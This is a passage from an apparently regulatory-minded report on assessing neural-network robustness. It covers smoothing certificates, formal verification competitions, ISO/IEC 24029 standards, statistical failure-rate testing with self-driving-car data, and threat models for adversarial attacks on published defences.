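The certificate holds only with a stated confidence, because the vote shares can only be estimated. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.001 chance that a certificate is wrong. If 9,900 of the copies receive the same label, the cautious estimate of the top probability is about 98.7%, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.11. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only about 1.6. Among 10,000 certified images, there could be up to ten false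 certificates on average, so a rule that accepts this method should state a maximum error probability.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* first removes the added noise with a 552-million-parameter model and then classifies the result with a 305-million-parameter one. Certifying one photograph requires running both models 10,000 times. The delay may be acceptable for an X-ray that can wait, but hardly for a car approaching a stop sign. The certificate also does not apply to the base classifier on its own, so the provider must sell the classifier that votes.

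### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

An early success came from aviation, where Katz and colleagues verified 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and uses the speeds and courses of two aircraft to advise whether to turn or carry on. The team proved, among other things, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course.

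These proofs cover whole ranges of flight conditions, not just small changes around one recorded flight. They were possible because the networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so engineers could state the dangerous conditions in ordinary units. Nobody can describe "every X-ray showing pneumonia" as a range of pixel values.

Verifiers have since improved a great deal. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs that competed on problems including ACAS Xu, malware detection and image classification. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It combines branch and bound with a method similar to interval arithmetic that gives tighter bounds by tracking how quantities depend on the inputs. The score is not an estimate for commercial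 products, because the entrants voted on which problems to include and many of the networks were small.

The results also show that finding errors is easier than proving their absence. One entrant, SuperSimple, combined a standard attack with an incomplete verifier. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, against the winner's 1,982. A market-surveillance authority with modest resources could therefore catch many violations, even if it had to leave the proofs to specialists.

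The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes how AI models can also write computer-checked proofs about conventional software. Such proofs could help show that a verifier has no bugs, but people would still need to define what the neural network should do.

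### Certified accuracy today

Certified accuracy on standard image datasets is still well below ordinary accuracy. The figures below come from Ladner and colleagues for complete verification, Hu and colleagues for sensitivity bounds, and Cohen and colleagues for smoothing. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Image set | Permitted change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
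|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | Complete verification | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Complete verification | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | Sensitivity bound | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | Sensitivity bound | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | Complete verification | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Sensitivity bound | 57.0% | 41.2% |
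| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Sensitivity bound | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

The L∞ and L2 rows are not directly comparable. Under an L2 limit of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each, compared with 2 steps per value in the first row.

Part of the shortfall comes from the proof methods rather than the models. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 verification tasks on six networks, of which 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Those unsolved tasks took almost 35 days of computing time. One wide CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. A narrower network had a higher certified accuracy, 66.0%, but a lower possible maximum,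 72.6%. A rule based on certified accuracy would favour the narrower network, although the wider one may be more robust.

The rest of the shortfall is a real loss of accuracy. At 8 steps per value, the best certified network in the table correctly classifies only 57.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, while one of the attack-resistant networks described earlier had a robust accuracy of 71.07% under the same limit. The 71.07% figure is not guaranteed, but a hospital might reasonably prefer that network to a certified one that makes many more mistakes on ordinary images.

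Results are still improving. The sensitivity-bound model for ImageNet has 2 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as models grew. At an L2 distance of 1, its certified accuracy remains below what smoothing achieved in 2019, though its certificates are absolute and take far less computation. For smoothing, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy on the MNIST digits at a distance of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. A legal threshold for certified accuracy would need regular review, and one that suits handwritten digits would rule out every current ImageNet model.

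### ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), *Methodology for the use of formal methods*, already describes how to use these proofs. It is part of a series on the robustness of neural networks. Under this standard, developers first describe the network as a mathematical model, then state the requirement mathematically, and finally apply a method that produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

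Its most useful contribution for lawmakers is a list of what a claim must contain. The standard uses "stability" to mean the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. A stability criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property that should hold. It must apply to the whole stated range, not only to examples. Developers may use it to compare two networks only if both perform the same task and the criterion has the same range and objective for each. For instance, a provider could not compare an L2 result for its own product with a competitor's L∞ result.

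Stability is not always desirable, because a network should respond to input changes that carry information. The standard therefore also defines sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. It recommends stability criteria for decisions where the right answer is known to be similar across the range of inputs. For an X-ray classifier, someone with medical knowledge has to confirm that similarity before engineers try to prove stability.

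ISO/IEC 24029-2 prescribes a method for assessing robustness but does not specify which ε to use or how many inputs need a certificate. A law that only required products to comply with it would therefore not ensure that they reach a known standard of safety. CEN/CENELEC's European draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, has the same text and is listed as in development, with a review that closed on 10 January 2023.

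### Guarantees for chosen inputs

ISO/IEC notes that a local guarantee does not extend to other images in the test set or to those of future patients. A provider could certify 1,000 easy X-rays and learn nothing about the difficult ones. An authority can reduce this problem by choosing the test images at random. Certified accuracy is then a statistical estimate for future images, and it depends on the test images resembling those in use.

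Where the method is fast enough, it is better to certify each input as it arrives. Suppose an attacker has already altered an X-ray by less than ε. If the altered image has a certificate at distance ε, the model gives the same answer for every image within that distance, including the original, so the attack cannot have changed the answer. The system could act on certified answers and send all other images to a radiologist.

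This would create more work for the radiologist. With the CIFAR-10 model that had a certified accuracy of 81.7%, up to 18.3% of images would need human review. The system would still act on some wrong answers, since a certificate does not show that the model classified the original image correctly. But a small alteration could not cause more of these errors, and an inspector could check this from the stored image and the model.

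### Pixel distance and harm

The size of a change in pixel values is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. If stickers cover 1% of a 224×224 picture of a stop sign and change the colour values there by half the scale, the L2 size of the change is about 19, far beyond any distance in the table. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also produce a large distance, although no driver would notice. A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover either case, or a switch to a new scanner.

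One reply is to define the permitted changes in physical terms. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that a model still labels a photograph of a car as "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The 2026 competition included networks that recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. These proofs cover a kind of change that a robot would encounter, but only for minute movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The approach is sound, but a robot needs guarantees for much larger movements.

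Pixel distance matters more when an attacker wants to escape notice. Someone who alters an X-ray in the hospital archive has to keep the changes small, or a radiologist may spot them. But people may still notice some changes with a small pixel distance and miss others with a large one. Whoever sets ε should therefore use both human viewers and software to test which changes are likely to go unnoticed.

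### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), a verifier that ignores rounding error gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic. Such a network could pass verification on one machine and behave differently on another. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. For an honestly trained network, rounding probably matters mainly when the score is very close to the threshold, but a regulator also has to consider a supplier who designs a network to pass the test.

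Verifiers can also contain ordinary mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe how a team led by Tobler found exploitable flaws in the code of a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but the team found adversarial examples within that distance for more images than the code had left uncertified. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one.

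These problems can be partly fixed. Developers can use networks that calculate with whole numbers, or verifiers that allow for the worst possible rounding. Tobler's team wrote a certifier and proved mathematically that it was correct. The competition organisers run every claimed counterexample on a fixed version of the software, and they hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. A legal certificate could likewise name the model file, software and hardware it covers, and the provider would have to renew it when any of them changed.

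### Language models

Certificates are hardest to apply to language models because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies text classifiers against a given number of edits. For example, a certificate could guarantee that changing two characters will not alter a spam filter's output, but it would not cover a paraphrase.

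Another obstacle is that most of these models use attention, a mechanism that adjusts how strongly each part of a text affects the others. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the formula based on margin and sensitivity does not apply. Researchers have designed substitutes for it, but Brau and colleagues know of no model of this type with certificates comparable to those of image classifiers. The sentence-classification network in the 2026 competition had about 4,000 parameters and took 30 numbers as input, so success on that problem is weak evidence that the same methods would work on a chatbot.

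Generated text also needs a different definition of a stable output. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that changing one token (a word or part of a word) affects the probabilities of all later ones. If the output were not allowed to change at all, even a harmless synonym would count as a failure. The paper instead proposes certificates that an attacker who tampers with a limited amount of training data cannot make the model produce a specified harmful output. The certificates do not cover changes to a user's prompt.

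*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) measures how models react to random changes to prompts that preserve their meaning. Correcting a systematic shift inside the model, without retraining, increased the share of examples with a certificate. This could support a rule about ordinary users who phrase the same question differently, but it would not protect against someone who searches for a wording that makes the model fail.

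## Failure rates over the intended conditions of use

Statistical tests can show how often a hospital's X-ray classifier will fail over a year of ordinary use, which a certificate cannot do because it covers only small changes to one image. Developers first describe the operating domain, the documented range of conditions a system has to work in. They then test a sample of cases from across that range and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, or on how far performance drops when conditions get worse.

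### Describing the operating domain

A full description lists the factors that vary, the permitted values of each and how often each value occurs. For the X-ray classifier, the factors might include the scanner model, the dose and the patient's age. The frequencies matter because the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of cases × failure rate in that condition)

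Suppose a hospital starts to take many more X-rays at the bedside, where the images are worse. With illustrative figures:

| Type of image | Failure rate | Share of images when tested | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scanner | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| Older scanner | 2% | 25% | 20% |
| Portable unit at the bedside | 8% | 5% | 40% |

The overall failure rate rises from 1.6% to 4.0%, although the model is the same and the manual permits all three types of image. A rule can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each type. If the failure rate is below 2% for every type, it stays below 2% for any mixture of them. This classifier would fail such a rule because of its results on bedside images, although its initial overall rate of 1.6% would have met an overall limit of 2%.

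### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes how to run such tests on neural networks. ISO (2025) wrote it as a companion to its standard on mathematical proofs, and ISO (2026) issued a version in February. In June 2026, ISO listed the vote on that version as closed and the standard as still under development, so the details may change.

The draft distinguishes in-domain robustness from out-of-domain robustness. One example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and a cheap microphone are within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the product on Austrian speakers doesn't mean that it has to work for them, but buyers can learn from the result what to expect if they use it in Austria.

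A change in proportions also counts as out-of-domain. If developers designed the recogniser for equal numbers of men and women, a customer whose speakers are 80% male is using it outside its domain. The hospital with more bedside X-rays is likewise outside the domain. A provider could then blame the hospital for the extra errors, so a legal definition of the domain should state which proportions it covers.

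The draft requires developers to set a threshold before each assessment and justify it in writing, but it contains no thresholds itself. It also lets developers wait until the design stage to choose a threshold based on the model's baseline performance, so a developer could look at early results and pick one that the model already meets. A regulator could prevent this by setting the threshold itself or by requiring developers to register it before they have any results.

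One of the robustness measures in the draft is the performance drop, which is the difference between a model's scores on the same test under normal and difficult conditions. Suppose the limit is a drop of 2 percentage points and the model scores 90% under both conditions. If testers use different patients for each condition, they need about 1,220 images per condition to show with 95% confidence that the true drop is below the limit. They need far fewer if they use "minimal pairs", meaning two versions of the same case that differ only in the condition under test. If the model gets one version right and the other wrong in 4% of pairs, about 270 pairs are enough. For X-rays, the second version would usually have to be simulated, since doctors can't expose patients to radiation twice just to test software.

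Testers can also count how often a specific change alters the output. For example, they can swap two neighbouring letters in a sentence and check whether a text classifier gives the same answer. This test avoids the expense of labelling data with correct answers, but a rule would also have to set a minimum accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer both times.

The draft also suggests treating a model's confidence in its answers as a sign of robustness. This is less useful for a regulator, because the early handwriting networks were highly confident in their wrong answers too.

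### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a rule limits the failure rate to 1 in 10,000. A product that fails exactly that often passes a single test with probability 0.9999, and it passes *n* independent tests with probability 0.9999ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be at most 5%, so they need

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

If a product passes about 30,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the maximum failure rate, so a maximum of 1% takes about 300 tests. The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years of running a single copy.

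This kind of confidence means that a product with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this confidence is not the probability that the product is safe. A provider who can try again after each failure has a better chance. A product exactly at the limit would have a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts. A rule should therefore require providers to report every attempt.

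A test that allows no failures also rejects many good products. Testers can reduce this problem by allowing a few failures in a longer test. All the plans below limit the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the product is 10 times better than the limit | Chance of passing if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% | 22% |
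| 1 | 47,400 | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | 169,600 | Over 99.9% | 77% |

A provider therefore needs either a product much better than the law demands or a very long test. For life-critical systems, neither is enough. Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails once in 10 billion hours on average and asked how long it would take to distinguish it from one that fails ten times as often. With a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, the test has to run until the third failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, that would take 342 years on average. They concluded that society must either accept a lower requirement or stop trying to prove such reliability by experiment, and they found neither appealing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical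 testing but also notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Dependent tests and combinations of conditions

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Medical images often aren't, because several may come from one patient, and a model that misreads one of them will probably misread the others. Suppose 30,000 X-rays come from 1,500 patients with 20 images each, and the correlation between errors on the same patient is 0.5. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent tests:

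30,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 2,860

If there are no failures, these tests support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 950, not 1 in 10,000. A rule that requires 30,000 tests should therefore specify whether it counts images, patients or hospitals.

Testing combinations of conditions requires even more tests. ISO requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and also in "meaningful combinations". Six factors with four settings each have 4,096 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every combination would take about 1.2 million tests.

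Testers can avoid most of this work by covering every pair of settings instead. Each image has a setting for all six factors, so it covers 15 pairs, and a balanced set of 4,800 images includes every pair of settings 300 times. Such a test may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as an old scanner, a low dose and a very large patient. Whoever decides which combinations are "meaningful" therefore needs to know which ones occur in practice.

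### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

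Zero deaths is an optimistic assumption. If the fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, an injury-free test would take about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show that cars are safe enough before they go on sale.

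Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven nearly the distance in the first calculation, but as a commercial service rather than a test before release. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% rarer than among human drivers in the same areas. The company's figures imply about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no more than about a seventh of the human rate.

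Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion on their own. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* also notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao and colleagues object that by then a car has usually been through simulations and design checks, and may have a simple backup that brings it to a safe stop. Their method lets assessors count this evidence without overstating what they know.

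Assessors state only how confident they are, before the road test, that the car has met an ambitious engineering goal. Many different beliefs about the failure rate are consistent with that one statement, and the method uses the most pessimistic of them. For a test without failures and a required confidence of 95%, the result simplifies to

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (*p* − *g*)

Here *n* is the number of miles, θ is the initial confidence, *p* is the limit the car has to meet and *g* is the engineering goal. If *p* is the human death rate and *g* is a hundredth of it, the required distances are:

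| Confidence before the road test | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Good evidence from design and simulation can therefore replace three-quarters of the driving, but sceptical assessors need more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. A provider has an interest in claiming 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on history, such as the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later turned out to have no safety faults, but that history is short for machine-learning products. One of the method's developers acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, that strong safety claims remain hard to prove.

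### Probabilistic robustness

When a computer can simulate the changing conditions, tests are much cheaper. Probabilistic robustness sets a minimum for the share of random perturbations that a model withstands. For an input *x* with the correct answer *y* and a random perturbation δ, the requirement is

P[*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*] ≥ 1 − κ

where κ is the permitted failure rate. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure applies to each image separately, so testers can see which patients are at risk. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every patient's image fails in 1% of simulations, or that 1% of patients have images that always fail. A rule could distinguish these cases by requiring, say, that 99% of images each have a failure rate below 1%.

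Showing this for 1,000 images takes about 300 simulations per image, or 300,000 in all, which a computer can run quickly. The simulations give precise information about noise or blur but very little about unusual anatomy, because they represent only 1,000 patients.

### Rare-event simulation

If the permitted failure rate is one in a million, even simulation becomes slow, because nearly all the runs succeed. Rare-event simulation directs the search towards failure. The ISO draft cites a method of this kind, called multilevel splitting, from a 2019 paper by Stefan Webb and colleagues. It works in steps:

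1. Generate 1,000 random perturbations of an image and record the margin between the model's score and the threshold for each.
2. Keep the 100 perturbations with the smallest margins, and note the largest margin among them as the new cut-off.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 to produce 1,000 new perturbations, all with margins below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until the margin reaches zero, which means that the model gives a wrong answer.

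Each round makes the event ten times rarer. If it takes six rounds to reach a failure, the estimated failure rate is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. If each new perturbation takes ten runs of the model to produce, the procedure takes about 51,000 runs. Under ideal conditions, its typical error would be about 23% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same precision.

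This saving depends on the margin shrinking gradually as the model approaches a failure. If failures occur in an isolated pocket where the margin drops suddenly, the search may miss it, which would make the estimate far too low. The new perturbations must also vary enough, or the procedure will keep exploring variants of one failure. ISO notes that statistical methods like this one can produce counterexamples but, unlike formal proofs, do not give guarantees.

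The result also depends on the assumed probabilities. A failure rate of one in a million under simulated noise does not apply if the real detector produces more noise or a different kind. Before a regulator accepts such a figure, the provider should show that the simulated perturbations match measurements from real equipment.

### Evidence from new cities

Performance often changes when a system moves to a new setting, as it did in the London breast-screening trial. Waymo reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. Its fleet would have met a limit of 0.75 in Phoenix but not in Los Angeles. Human drivers also had a higher injury-crash rate in Los Angeles, but only by 28%, compared with 54% for Waymo. The fleet was still much safer than human drivers in both cities.

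| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

An independent comparison also found large differences between cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), a study by American car insurers' research institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles. It counts all crashes that a driver would normally report to the police, including those without injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

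San Francisco is Waymo's best city compared with human drivers if only injury crashes count, but one of its two weakest in the IIHS study. The two analyses also cover different periods and calculate the human rate differently, so the definition of a crash may not explain the whole gap. But a regulator who set a limit without defining "failure" would let companies choose whichever figure made them look safer.

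Waymo (2026) reports that its safety performance held up as it added airports, enlarged its San Francisco service area and analysed Atlanta for the first time. In Atlanta, its cars had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. This is weak evidence by itself, because drivers who crashed at exactly the human rate would also have had none about 30% of the time. The 86% reduction in injury crashes is much stronger evidence, because these crashes are common enough to give a meaningful comparison.

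All these figures are for surface streets, not freeways, in cities that don't get much snow. The figures are good evidence of safety under those conditions, but they cannot show how the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

### Monitoring after the world changes

The main objection to a statistical guarantee is that it holds only for the conditions that testers sampled, and those conditions change when a hospital buys a new scanner or a city redesigns its junctions. The usual response is to keep measuring the failure rate. The ISO draft requires developers to collect representative data regularly while the product is in use and to check them against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a model keeps learning, developers must test each update on both old and new data.

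How well monitoring works depends on how common failures are. Suppose the X-ray classifier misses 2% of pneumonia cases, and a software update on the scanner raises this to 4%. To have a 90% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for about 580 patients with pneumonia. If it sees ten a day, that takes 58 days, during which the classifier misses about 12 more patients than it would have at the old rate. Those patients may be harmed, but monitoring keeps the higher miss rate from continuing for years.

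Increases in failure rates take longer to detect when the failures are rare. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a doubling of its injury crash rate would become clear in about five weeks. If its death rate matched that of human drivers, there would be about one death every 23 weeks, and detecting a doubling would take more than five years. Regulators can use more frequent events, such as minor crashes, as an early warning. This assumes that the rates of minor crashes and deaths rise together, which may not be true if a change causes only severe crashes.

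Results can also arrive too late, as they did for missed cancers in the London trial. The recall rate, however, revealed the threshold problem within weeks. A monitoring rule should therefore include some measures available within days, such as the share of patients the model flags, even though these indicate harm only indirectly.

Authorities need to know how much a product is used as well as how often it fails. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the IIHS could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies must report crashes but don't have to disclose comparable mileage, so their crash rates are hard to assess. A legislature could fix this at little cost by requiring companies to report both crashes and driverless mileage.

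Re-testing also takes time. If a provider updates its model every month and has to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 each time, it needs 360,000 new labelled cases a year. It could reuse the same cases, but the developers might then tune the model to them, even unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues propose a partial solution: assessors state what they know about how the old and new failure rates are related, so that some of the earlier evidence still counts. But they warn against relying on trends. A steady fall in how often human drivers have to take over from a self-driving car is useful for planning, but it does not show that the next version is safe.

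For incidental changes, monitoring largely resolves the objection when failures are fairly common, feedback is quick and a single failure does limited damage. It works for many products that sort documents or flag images for review. It is much weaker for systems whose first failure may kill someone, which also need backups that do not depend on the model.

### When someone chooses the inputs

The objection is harder to answer when a person picks the inputs. The linear classifier in the earlier worked example would pass any probabilistic robustness test that uses small random changes, but a deliberately chosen change of the same size reverses its answer.

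Monitoring does not solve this problem either. Someone who finds an altered image that opens a face-recognition gate can reuse it and share it. The failure rate then depends on how many people have the image, which no test before sale could have measured. The provider can block the image after learning of the attack, but that may be too late if a smuggler needed to get through only once.

The ISO draft nevertheless classifies resistance to adversarial examples as in-domain robustness. It suggests measuring the error rate under attacks up to a fixed size, and it names some attack methods. A stronger attack may find more errors, so the result is meaningful only if the rule also specifies how capable the attacker is.

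## Resistance to a specified attacker

Resistance to attack is well defined only for a given threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change. For example, a provider can claim that its X-ray classifier still classifies 70% of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels. Testers check such a claim by attacking the model themselves, so the result depends heavily on how well they attack it.

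### What the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, argue that without a threat model a claim of robustness is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. With illustrative limits, threat models for two products could look like this:

| | X-ray classifier | Face-recognition gate |
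|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the classifier miss pneumonia | Pass as somebody else |
| Knowledge | The model and all its parameters | How the model works, but not its parameters |
| Permitted changes | Up to 2 steps per pixel | Anything a traveller could wear without attracting attention |
| Budget | No limit on computing | €10,000 and 50 trials on a similar gate |

The attacker's goal matters because not every error helps the attacker. Someone who sends out malware wants a filter to classify it as harmless and gains nothing if the filter blocks a harmless program.

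Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full details of the model, and "black-box" if the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the 19th century. A system may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if its owner can easily replace the secret and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A model's parameters hardly qualify, because replacing them means retraining the model.

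The specification usually limits how far the attacker can change an image's pixels, which describes real attackers poorly. Carlini and colleagues accept this but consider it almost certain that a model that fails under small pixel changes will also fail under more realistic attacks. Tests with a pixel limit are therefore useful for screening out weak models, although passing one is much weaker evidence about realistic attacks than failing one.

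An attack that goes beyond the stated limits does not refute the provider's claim. If a provider promises resistance to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a change of 3 shows at most that the promise was too narrow to be useful. So providers have a reason to specify weak attackers if they can write their own threat models.

### Robust accuracy as an upper limit

Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack that the testers tried on it:

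measured robust accuracy = share of test images *x* for which *f*(*a*(*x*)) is correct for every attack *a* in *A*

Here *A* is the set of attacks, and *a*(*x*) is the altered image that attack *a* produces from *x*. Adding another attack to *A* can lower this figure but never raise it, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, while a certificate gives a lower limit.

Testers have to combine the results of different attacks image by image, counting the model as correct on an image only if every attack fails. Suppose they run three attacks on 100 X-rays that the model otherwise classifies correctly, and each attack fools it on a different 20. Accuracy is 80% under each attack alone, but an attacker who can choose among the three succeeds on 60 images, so the robust accuracy is 40%.

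Some results reveal that a test was faulty. One example is when an attacker who may change an image without limit fails, since they could have replaced it with a different picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five such warning signs and cautioned that the list might be incomplete. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat defences that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the absence of these signs does not show that a defence is sound. An authority could use such a checklist to reject a poor test report, but not to approve a product.

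### Published defences that failed

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defences in three studies. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 from three such conferences. They also estimated how many defences in each period had already faced "adaptive" attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence:

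| Study | Defences | Result | Already tested with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 5 added no robustness, 3 added a little, 2 helped only on simple images | Almost none |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 failed completely, 1 failed partly, 2 did not have the flaw | About a third |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All 13 had much lower accuracy than their developers reported | Nearly all |

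One of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven defences obstructed the usual search for adversarial examples without removing the examples. The models therefore scored as highly robust in tests based on that search, but an attacker who searched differently could still fool them.

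The 13 defences from the last study are the most worrying, because nearly all their developers had tried adaptive attacks. Many, though, had reused an attack that others had adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own, but no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences. The study shows that independent reviewers at leading conferences had accepted 13 faulty evaluations, but not what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas.

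A rule that lists specific attacks would therefore encourage the same mistake. Each new defence needs a test designed for it, which takes time and expertise. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that conclusion with AI agents. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These figures date from March 2025 and are probably too low for current agents. If agents become reliable at this task, authorities could run a tailored test on every product.

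### Adversarial training

One of the two defences without the flaw was adversarial training, which teaches a model with altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a contest between two sides:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples of [ the maximum over permitted δ of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

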